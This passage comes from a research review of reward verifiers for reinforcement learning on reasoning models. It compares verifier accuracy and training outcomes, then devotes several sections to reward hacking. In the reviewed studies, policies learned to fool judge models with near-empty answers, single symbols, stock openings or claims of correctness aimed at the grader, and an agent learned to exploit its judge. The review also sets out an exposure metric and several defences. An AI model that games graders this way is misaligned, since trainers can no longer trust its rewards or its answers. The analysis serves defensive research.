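Xu and colleagues also trained both policies with Prime Verifier on 5,000 questions from DeepscaleR, whose answers are mostly plain numbers. Those policies scored 53.0% and 55.8% on HardVerify-Math, 6 to 7 points lower than when they were trained with the same verifier on the harder-to-check questions. Weak rules may therefore hurt training partly because developers leave out questions that the rules can't mark.

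A version of TinyV that writes out its reasoning trained a policy of about the same quality, but the run took 53.7 hours instead of 18.7.

### Numerical answers and mathematical objects

Aggarwal and colleagues report the largest effect of a verifier on training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base six times, once for each combination of two datasets and three verifiers. They used each verifier alone, not as part of a hybrid. One dataset, DeepscaleR, has mostly numerical answers. The other, the Principia Collection, has about 249,000 graduate-level problems whose answers are mathematical objects such as matrices and piecewise functions.

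| Training data | Verifier | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12.5 | 18.1 | 13.3 |
| DeepscaleR | math-verify | 23.0 | 44.6 | 28.7 |
| DeepscaleR | General-Verifier | 25.0 | 45.7 | 29.9 |
| DeepscaleR | GPT-OSS-120B | 24.2 | 46.1 | 30.5 |
| Principia Collection | math-verify | 5.5 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| Principia Collection | General-Verifier | 0.4 | 31.1 | 9.5 |
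| Principia Collection | GPT-OSS-120B | 22.7 | 43.6 | 31.8 |

Policies trained on DeepscaleR with the best and worst verifiers scored less than 2 points apart. On the Principia Collection, the gap was 22 points, and training with General-Verifier left the policy worse than before. On the four tests whose answers are mathematical objects, average accuracy was 11.3% before training. It was 8.3% after training with General-Verifier, 14.9% with math-verify and 29.7% with GPT-OSS-120B.

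Which dataset worked better also depended on the verifier. With GPT-OSS-120B, the policy learned slightly more from the Principia Collection than from DeepscaleR. With either of the other verifiers, it learned far more from DeepscaleR, even when tested on questions about mathematical objects. A developer who has only a weak verifier may therefore do better to train on easily checked questions than on questions that resemble the intended use.

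Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even a slightly imperfect verifier can badly damage training. But General-Verifier was more than slightly imperfect, given how many wrong answers it accepted in their labelled test. The comparison also favours GPT-OSS-120B. That model wrote the problems in the Principia Collection, answered each one eight times and judged which of its answers were equivalent. The majority answer became the reference. As the verifier, it was therefore comparing the policy's answers with references in its own style, by its own standard of equivalence. A different model, o3, graded the tests on mathematical objects, so the policy's gains there reflect more than agreement with GPT-OSS-120B, though such agreement could explain part of the gap between verifiers.

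The six runs also do not show that a small verifier must fail on such answers. Qwen3-4B agreed with people more often than General-Verifier in the same labelled test, but Aggarwal and colleagues did not train a policy with it as the verifier. GPT-OSS-120B also takes less computation to run than its name suggests, because it uses only about 5.1 billion of its parameters for each token, though it still needs enough memory for all of them.

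### Why recall matters most on hard or varied questions

GRPO learns from a group of responses only if the verifier accepts some and rejects others. Suppose a policy answers a hard question correctly 10% of the time and writes eight responses per group. With a perfect verifier, 57% of groups have mixed rewards, but only 34% do if the verifier randomly rejects half of the correct answers. On an easy question that the policy gets right 70% of the time, the figures are 94% and 97%. The wrong rejections still weaken the training signal on the easy question, but they don't remove it.

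Xu and colleagues observed this loss in training. Early on, Prime Verifier marked every response wrong for 50% of the questions, while the language models that rechecked its verdicts did so for only 35%. The policy had therefore produced a correct answer to about 15% of the questions without receiving any reward. The gap narrowed later, as the policy improved and more groups of responses contained an answer that the rules could recognise.

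They also prove that false negatives reduce how far the policy moves at each training step, assuming that accuracy rises steadily but never doubles in one step. This result fits the slower learning they observed, although larger steps are not always better.

The form of the answer matters because rules that cannot match a question's reference answer will keep rejecting correct answers, however many are sampled. A model verifier that recognises the policy's form of the answer would make the question usable. A dataset whose answers are plain numbers has few such questions, which probably explains why the choice of verifier made so little difference on DeepscaleR in Aggarwal and colleagues' experiment.

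### Why gains on labelled answers shrink in training

A verifier can improve greatly on a difficult test set but hardly change the rewards, because the rules already decide most cases. Huang and colleagues measured these figures on DeepscaleR answers for the rules and for each complete hybrid.

| Verifier | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| math-verify alone | 0.995 | 0.935 |
| with the untrained model | 0.986 | 0.968 |
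| with R1-Distill-Verifier | 0.983 | 0.973 |
| with General-Verifier | 0.994 | 0.987 |

Fine-tuning had raised the model's recall by an average of 13 points on the answers that math-verify rejected, but it raised the complete hybrid's recall by only half a point and slightly lowered its precision. The policy would have received almost the same rewards from either verifier, as long as its answers resembled those in the test.

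The test answers may not have closely resembled the policy's answers in training, because they came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a much stronger model. Rules reject fewer correct answers from weaker models, so the second stage may have had fewer mistakes to correct in training than in the test.

A verifier's test set can also contain kinds of answer that never come up in the policy's training. In Chen and colleagues' test, xVerify-7B was 41 points more accurate than math-verify overall, but only 7 points more accurate on the mathematical questions (94.9% against 87.7%). Its accuracy on the other questions would not affect a policy training only on mathematics. In a later version of the paper, they used xVerify to reward Qwen2.5-7B and report an 18.4% improvement over direct generation, a larger gain than with math-verify.

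*CoSineVerifier* (2025) draws a stronger conclusion, claiming a direct correlation between a verifier's capability and the policy's performance. Its researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 42,000 competition problems with different verifiers. Training with math-verify gave worse results on AIME 2024 and 2025 than training with their own tool-using verifiers. But the two competitions have only 60 problems in total, and in Huang and colleagues' runs the better classifier did not train the better policy.

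The gain from the untrained model in Huang and colleagues' experiment is larger than we would expect from its recall. Recall on DeepscaleR rose from 0.935 to 0.968, so if errors were random, the learning signal would be at most about 3.5% stronger. Training with rules alone had added 14 points, so a signal 3.5% stronger would add about half a point. The actual gain was 2.3 points. The recovered answers may have been concentrated on hard questions from which the policy could otherwise learn nothing. The larger gain could also be due to chance, since a second run with the same verifier could easily differ by a point or more.

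Choosing the best checkpoint from each run adds to the uncertainty. Huang and colleagues appear to have chosen theirs by benchmark score, which tends to inflate the reported scores, especially when accuracy fluctuates during a run. Aggarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by using a separate validation set.

### Is there a minimum size or accuracy?

Gupta and Joshi's review cites two results that suggest a minimum standard for model verifiers. In one, the policy's reward levelled off at 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter verifier and at 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one. In the other, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

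The first result is hard to interpret unless the same judge scored both policies. If each verifier scored the policy trained with it, a stricter verifier would give a lower reward to an equally good policy. Size alone is also a poor predictor of whether a verifier helps training, since verifiers with 1.5 billion parameters improved training in several of the experiments above, mostly as the second stage of a hybrid.

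The second result fits the runs on the Principia Collection, where General-Verifier, at 82.7% agreement with people, harmed the policy and GPT-OSS-120B, at 95.2%, helped it. But on DeepscaleR, General-Verifier trained a slightly better policy than math-verify did. Its weights were the same in both runs, so the difference was how accurately it could judge each dataset's answers. A threshold of 81% or 92% therefore applies only to the kind of answer researchers used to measure it.

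A judge with 81% accuracy on a test with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers has a Youden index of 0.62. If its errors are random, theory predicts that the policy will learn more slowly but not get worse. When a judge this accurate does make a policy worse, the likely reason is that its errors follow patterns that the policy can learn to produce.

### Qwen policies and random rewards

Every policy in these comparisons is a Qwen model, and most of the training and testing was in mathematics. This matters because Qwen models can improve in training even when the reward carries no information about correctness. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) cites the finding that they get better at MATH when rewarded at random, for incorrect answers, or for format alone. It suggests that the models may already have useful habits that almost any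 training brings out, or that they may have seen the test problems before. Its own MATH experiments use Llama-3.2-3B to avoid this problem.

Qwen2.5 may also have been trained on some of the other tests. AIME 2024 took place in February 2024 and Qwen2.5 came out that September, so its training data could have included the problems and their solutions.

A random reward has a Youden index of zero, so any improvement it produces must come from something other than learning which answers are right. A Qwen policy may gain more from this effect with the hybrid than with rules alone, and the hybrid's 2.3-point advantage would then partly reflect that difference. The hybrid accepts some answers that rules reject, so more groups of answers to hard questions have mixed rewards and produce an update. If almost any update helps a Qwen model, the hybrid could train a better policy even if its extra acceptances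 were random.

Researchers could test this by accepting the same number of rejected answers at random and comparing the result with the real hybrid. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues report such a control, and neither group ran the simpler check of repeating the comparison with a Llama policy. The differences on the Principia Collection are harder to explain this way, because the same Qwen policy more than doubled its average score with one verifier and lost over a quarter of it with another.

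## Empty and evasive answers that earn reward

Some verifiers accept answers that don't attempt the question. This happened when Huang and colleagues trained a policy with R1-Distill-Verifier. Late in the run, the policy began to submit a single punctuation mark or a long string of random characters, and the verifier accepted both as matching the reference answer.

Empty and evasive answers don't resemble real attempts, unlike reversed and altered answers. Some are almost empty. Others consist of a stock opening to a solution with nothing after it, or a bare claim that the answer is right, sometimes worded as an instruction to the grader. A hybrid verifier gives no protection, because its rules reject all of these answers and it sends rejected answers to the language model.

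### A probe with 471 problems

After the failed run, Huang and colleagues wrote 13 types of wrong answers, two of which the policy had already discovered. They paired each of 471 DeepscaleR problems with one answer of every type, making 6,123 cases that a verifier should reject. The table gives the percentage that each verifier accepted, averaged over the 13 types and for the type it accepted most often.

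| Verifier | Writes reasoning first | Average accepted | Worst type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | yes | 6.2 | 12.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | yes | 23.7 | 77.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | yes | 12.3 | 25.5 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | yes | 18.8 | 35.0 |
| General-Verifier (1.5B) | yes | 7.7 | 28.5 |
| xVerify-0.5B | no | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| xVerify-3B | no | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | yes | 3.7 | 11.5 |
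| Qwen2.5-72B | yes | 1.2 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | yes | 12.0 | 37.8 |

The smallest xVerify model accepted about five of the 6,123 answers. Models specialised in mathematics did worse than general models of the same size. R1-Distill-Verifier did worse than the model Huang and colleagues had made it from, even though it judged ordinary answers better.

R1-Distill-Verifier accepted 29.5% of the near-empty answers in this probe, but Lyu and colleagues found one symbol that it accepted on 63% of the same problems. An average over several answers of one type can therefore understate how exploitable a verifier is, because a policy needs to find only one answer that the verifier often accepts.

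### Why direct verdicts are harder to fool

Huang and colleagues give two explanations for the gap between xVerify and the generative verifiers. The first is that written reasoning can go wrong before the verdict. A direct-verdict verifier avoids this because it produces no intermediate text. In one of their examples, the reference answer was 0.3 and the policy had submitted a single symbol. The generative verifier treated the symbol as a set containing 0.3 and judged that set equivalent to the number, in effect copying the missing answer from the reference.

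The second explanation is that a generative verifier is trained to produce whole passages of text, and may learn misleading links between an answer's style and the verdict. A direct-verdict verifier is trained only to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, which should teach it to ignore style.

The probe cannot separate these explanations, because xVerify differs from the others in both its output and its training. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, provide some of the missing comparisons. They submitted ten answers with no real content, all near-empty text or stock openings, to questions from five test sets. Qwen2.5-7B without verifier training accepted these answers 12.6% of the time when it printed only yes or no, and 40.4% of the time when it reasoned first and took a majority vote over five attempts. The verifier that Su and colleagues had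 trained from the same model to print only a verdict accepted them 1.1% of the time.

For a model of this size, both explanations therefore have some support. Neither a direct verdict nor training is enough by itself to keep acceptance rates low. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% when it printed only a verdict and 50.9% when it reasoned and voted. General-Verifier, a trained verifier that reasons first, accepted 9.7% on average, but it accepted one stock opening on 87.0% of competition problems. The verifiers with very low rates in these two studies were trained for the task and gave a direct verdict.

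### Larger judges and the question in the prompt

Larger models do not reliably accept fewer contentless answers. Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the smallest had the lowest acceptance rates. But its verdicts had a kappa of only 0.10 with human labels, so it could hardly judge answers at all. The rates rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Among commercial models, GPT-4o accepted 14.6% of the contentless answers and Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4%.

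Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% of contentless answers in Zhao and colleagues' study but 1.2% in Huang and colleagues'. The difference in prompts probably explains most of this gap. Zhao and colleagues included the question, while Huang and colleagues gave their untrained judges only the two answers. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question, the model's rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. They suspect that large models solve the problem themselves and accept the response because their own solution matches the reference, without properly checking the response.

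This also weakens the evidence that fine-tuning made R1-Distill-Verifier more fragile. Only the fine-tuned version received the question, so the difference in prompts could explain some of the rise from 12.3% to 18.8%. Lyu and colleagues kept the same two prompts, so their comparison has the same problem.

Developers could leave out the question, but a verifier sometimes needs it to tell whether two answers are equivalent. The benefit also varies. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, removing the question lowered the large model's rate only from 62.3% to 50.1%. When Lyu and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-35B, a 2026 model, without the question, it still accepted one punctuation mark as an answer on 84.7% of problems. Under the same conditions, Qwen3.8-27B accepted each contentless answer at most 1.5% of the time.

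### What happens in training

Huang and colleagues audited their training runs with GPT-4o. At each checkpoint, they drew 1,000 training questions, sampled the policy's responses and compared the verifier's average reward with the reward based on GPT-4o's labels.

With R1-Distill-Verifier as the second stage of a hybrid, the verifier's reward and GPT-4o's agreed until about step 450 on DeepscaleR. Then the verifier's reward jumped, GPT-4o's fell steeply and the policy's test accuracy collapsed. The rewards separated at about step 400 on Skywork-OR1 and step 200 on WebInstruct-Verified, where the gap reached about 0.2. The benchmark scores in the previous section understate the damage because they came from the best checkpoint of each run, and the final checkpoint was much worse.

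When Huang and colleagues used xVerify-3B instead, its reward and GPT-4o's never differed by more than 0.0036 at the published checkpoints. The gap was 0.0011 at step 50 and 0.0029 at step 550, while accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 6.9% to 21.7%. This was a single run, and it lasted only about 100 steps past the point where the other run had failed. GPT-4o can also accept answers with no content, so a small gap could mean that both models were accepting them. The steady rise on AIME makes that unlikely, because a policy that had stopped answering questions would have scored close to zero.

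Zhao and colleagues began their study after a similar collapse with a much larger judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with rewards from Qwen2.5-72B, and the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94.26% of the trained policy's outputs contained only the same stock opening, and nearly all the rest were variations on it. The judge rated about 90% of these outputs correct.

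Chance affects whether a policy finds such a flaw, so one run without a collapse is weak evidence that a verifier is safe. Gupta and Joshi describe a study, *AdvJudge-Zero*, in which policies trained on MATH against the same kind of judge collapsed in five of ten runs that differed only in their random seed. Most of the collapsed policies wrote nothing, and the behaviour became fixed within about 170 steps.

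A judge that decides only part of the reward can also fail. In *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), AI agents carry out tasks with simulated phone apps such as email and calendars. The verifier compares each action that changes something with a list of correct actions. It checks fixed details such as identifiers exactly, and a 70-billion-parameter language model judges free text. During reinforcement learning, an agent learned to exploit the first version of this judge in search tasks. These tasks mainly involve looking things up, so the judge's verdict on the final message probably decided most of the reward. Froger and colleagues stopped the exploit by adding a check on the message's style.

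The exact checks made that verifier much more reliable. On 450 labelled runs, the full system had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.95, compared with 0.53 and 0.83 for a language model judging alone.

### Exposure

The untrained DeepSeek model accepted 23.6% of near-empty answers in the probe, but the policy that Huang and colleagues trained with it never exploited this weakness. They suggest that the policy was too weak to do so. Lyu and colleagues give a more precise explanation in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, the November 2026 study that tested their symbol on R1-Distill-Verifier.

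GRPO can reinforce a pattern only if the policy produces it and the verifier accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore define a pattern's exposure as

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat p \times \text{FPR}$$

where $N$ is the number of responses per training step, $\hat p$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that show the pattern (its propensity), and FPR is the share of problems on which the verifier accepts it. The result is the number of rewarded responses that the pattern should earn in each step at the start of training.

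Suppose a training step has 256 responses, 1% of them show some pattern, and the verifier accepts those responses 60% of the time. The pattern's exposure is 256 × 0.01 × 0.60, or about 1.5 rewarded responses per step. A second pattern that the verifier accepts 95% of the time, but that appears in only 0.2% of responses, has an exposure of about 0.5. The first pattern is therefore the greater danger when measured by exposure, even though the second would rank higher in a test of the verifier alone.

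To test the idea, Lyu and colleagues had to make contentless answers more common, because their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced only 19 in 174,760 responses. They fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of them with contentless ones. These followed 14 patterns, consisting of the 13 types from the earlier probe and the stock openings from Zhao and colleagues. Each pattern replaced 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The researchers rotated these percentages across three starting policies so that every pattern had each percentage once. This kept a policy's tendency to produce a pattern from depending on how easily that pattern fooled the verifiers.

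Lyu and colleagues then ran GRPO for 300 steps in 36 main runs. Of these, 24 combined four verifiers with the three starting policies and two sets of questions, one hard and one easy. Nine more tested three other verifiers on hard questions, and three used policies that had seen no contentless examples. The seven verifiers included R1-Distill-Verifier, the model behind it, xVerify-0.5B and General-Verifier. They counted a pattern as exploited once the share of test outputs that were wrong answers of that type accepted by the verifier had risen by at least 5 percentage points at two evaluations in a row.

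Policies exploited the verifier in 12 of the 36 runs. The table compares four measures for predicting exploitation before training. The first column gives the number of runs in which the measure was highest for the pattern the policy exploited first. AUROC, called AUC earlier for verifier scores, is the chance that the measure is higher for an exploited pattern than for an unexploited one in the 24 core runs.

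| Measure before training | First exploited pattern ranked highest | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| FPR alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Verifier's accuracy on ordinary answers | – | 0.379 |

Accuracy on ordinary answers predicted exploitation worse than guessing, which would score 0.5. It is a single figure for the whole verifier, so it cannot distinguish between patterns, and the more accurate verifier was sometimes the one that failed. R1-Distill-Verifier had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, yet policies exploited it from all three starting points on hard questions. The original model it was trained from had an accuracy of 0.933, and a policy exploited it from only one. The original model accepted two of the most dangerous answers on 13% and 37% of problems, compared with 63% and 61% for R1-Distill-Verifier. It may have escaped exploitation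 in Huang and colleagues' experiment because its flaws earned reward too rarely for the policy to learn them.

FPR alone still predicted quite well whether a policy would ever exploit a pattern. Its AUROC was only 0.037 lower than exposure's, probably because many of the patterns were almost never accepted by verifiers, and either measure would rank those as safe. Exposure was much better at predicting which of several real weaknesses a policy would exploit first.

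Lyu and colleagues also recorded predictions before ten further runs. In six, they seeded only two patterns, chosen so that the one with the higher propensity had the lower FPR. For example, one pattern had a propensity of 2.1% and an FPR of 61%, for an exposure of 3.3, while the other had a propensity of 0.6% and an FPR of 90%, for an exposure of 1.35. The policy exploited the first pattern by step 60. Predictions based on exposure were correct in all six runs. In the other four runs, a rule blocked one pattern, and the predictions were correct in three.

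Doubling a pattern's exposure also roughly halved the number of steps before the policy exploited it. In the main runs, the policy exploited no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 within 300 steps. It would therefore probably not have exploited the pattern in the example, which has an exposure of 1.5, in a run of this length, though it might in a longer one.

### Why hard questions matter

All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on hard questions, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy questions, which it had solved five to seven times, even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread.

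This happens because GRPO scores each response relative to the others in its group. Early in training, the vulnerable verifiers accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard questions and 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones. An empty answer that earned reward on a hard question was often the only success in its group, and its advantage was about 2.6 times as large as on an easy question.

The sign of the average advantage can change too. Suppose the verifier accepts a pattern 60% of the time. On hard questions, where it accepts about 21% of all responses, the pattern earns more than the group's average. On easy questions, where it accepts about 64%, the pattern earns slightly less, so training discourages it. Lyu and colleagues tried a score that takes this into account,

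$$\hat p \times \frac{\text{FPR} - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

where $q$ is the share of the starting policy's outputs that the verifier accepts. This raised the AUROC to 0.993. The hard and easy sets also drew on different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast, but the two groups of questions differed in the same way when the researchers looked at DeepscaleR problems alone.

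Exposure predicts only which pattern a policy exploits first. In four of the six two-pattern runs, the policy first exploited the more common pattern, even though the verifier accepted the other one more often. In three of those four runs, the other pattern later took over. Once the first pattern makes up most of a group, its reward is no longer above average, and a pattern that the verifier accepts more often can replace it.

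The study was limited to one small policy, questions with whole-number answers and 14 known patterns. Contentless examples made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data in the main runs. They made up 3% to 3.8% in the two-pattern runs, which are more realistic but still artificial. The prediction also failed in one of the nine runs with the additional verifiers, where General-Verifier had an exposure of 2.74 but the policy did not exploit it.

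The natural rate of contentless answers that Lyu and colleagues found, 19 in 174,760, may also help explain how larger runs can fail without seeding. At that rate, a step with the 8,192 responses that Huang and colleagues sampled would contain about one contentless answer, while a run with 256 responses per step would produce one about every 36 steps. These frequencies are not directly comparable, however, because each response has less influence on the update in a larger batch.

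### Does the kind of error matter more than the rate?

Egashira and colleagues planted errors in an otherwise exact checker for arithmetic tasks, so they always knew which answers were correct. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the policy reached 85.6% accuracy with correct rewards. When the checker also accepted wrong answers that contained the trigger word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%. When the trigger was instead a polite opening word, accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The policy did not learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time, because it brought too little extra reward.

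The damage depended on how often the policy used the trigger at the start and on how much more reward a response earned with it than without it. Lyu and colleagues give a similar account, although the two groups used different tasks and kinds of checker. Policies can also adapt to systematic false negatives. When the checker rejected answers in English, the policy switched to Chinese.

Gupta and Joshi conclude from this study and others, in their October 2026 review, that the rate of errors matters less than their structure, meaning whether they are random or systematic and, above all, whether the policy can learn to trigger them. They also cite a case in which frequent false positives did little harm. Incomplete unit tests for short Python programs accepted many wrong programs and inflated the training reward, but accuracy on separate tests did not change, and the false positives did not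 become more common over 800 steps.

The conclusion is right as a warning about average error rates, as the earlier example of the rewarded phrase shows, but rates measured for each pattern still matter. In the exposure study, R1-Distill-Verifier and its original model had the same type of flaw, and the difference in FPR largely determined which one failed. Rates also matter for errors that a policy cannot exploit. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, wrong reference answers lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when they made up 10% of the data and by 9.8 points when they made up all of it.

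The evidence that the structure of a verifier's errors generally matters more than their rate is also thin. Gupta and Joshi take the distinction from a study by Egashira and colleagues, who specified the errors by hand, and apply it to experiments with different models, tasks and training budgets. Of the 46 studies in the review that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Egashira and colleagues caution that real verifiers may have several interacting faults that depend on both the question and the response.

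### Defences

Zhao and colleagues tried to fix the problem by adding empty answers to a verifier's training data. They took 20,000 questions from the 160,000 examples used by Su and colleagues, had GPT-4o-mini write a solution to each, and kept only the first sentence of each solution. These sentences typically restate the task without solving it, so the researchers labelled them all as incorrect answers. They then trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on the combined data.

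The 7-billion-parameter verifier accepted the ten contentless answers 0.1% of the time on average, and at most 2.9% of the time for any one answer on any test set. Su and colleagues' verifier, a fair comparison because it had the same base model and the original data, accepted them 1.1% of the time on average and 11.5% at worst. The extra examples therefore removed most of an already small problem. They did not make the verifier noticeably stricter with ordinary answers, since its kappa with human labels was 0.90, compared with 0.91 without them.

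None of the ten test answers appeared in the added training data, so the verifier had learned more than a list of phrases. But many of the test answers were stock openings similar to the training sentences. Zhao and colleagues did not test bare claims of correctness or random characters, and they did not train a policy against the new verifier.

*AdvJudge-Zero* did include that step. According to Gupta and Joshi, it searched for short strings that fooled a judge, retrained the judge to reject them and then used the retrained judge in GRPO. The average number of false positives in a run fell from 655 to 42, and the retrained judges prevented all eight collapses that had occurred on two datasets. A second search, however, found new strings that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. The policies had not found these strings during training, but a longer run or a different policy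 might.

Blocking known patterns with a rule takes fewer resources but is less effective. Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a filter that rejected the pattern the policy had exploited first. In both, the policy exploited another pattern, only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs. Listing every pattern to block is probably impossible. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million short texts for phrases similar in meaning to three known stock openings, and GPT-4o accepted one of the new phrases on half of the GSM8K questions.

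A trained direct-verdict verifier has the best record so far. Besides the xVerify-3B run, Lyu and colleagues trained six policies that had already learned to produce contentless answers against xVerify-0.5B, and none exploited it. It accepted no pattern on more than 0.4% of problems, so even a pattern that made up 4% of responses would have earned one reward about every 24 steps. However, xVerify can reject correct answers in unusual forms, and Gupta and Joshi note that policies trained with it scored only 0.8 points higher than those trained with math-verify. Researchers have tested these verifiers mainly on contentless answers that fool other models, so the verifiers may have different weaknesses that nobody has looked for.

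Occasional checks by a trusted grader give limited protection. Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with an exact one at every tenth step. Learning was then delayed instead of stalling permanently, but the exact checker was needed at every second step to prevent a collapse. Even then, the policy kept producing the trigger. If the trusted grader were a large model, it would have to judge half of all responses, an expense that a small verifier is meant to avoid.

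Developers can measure their exposure to such answers before a training run. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 responses from each starting policy for each set of questions, about 5% of the number in one of their training runs, and tested each pattern on the verifier. This works only for known patterns, and a pattern that never appears in 4,000 samples could still occur in up to 0.075% of responses, or about six per step in a run with 8,192 responses per step.

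A sudden fall in response length during training is a warning sign that is easy to monitor. It accompanied the collapse that Zhao and colleagues observed. When an exploit took over in Lyu and colleagues' runs, responses became so short that the runs finished in about half the usual time. Developers would still need to read a sample of the answers that earn reward, because response length would not fall if a policy filled its responses with long meaningless text.
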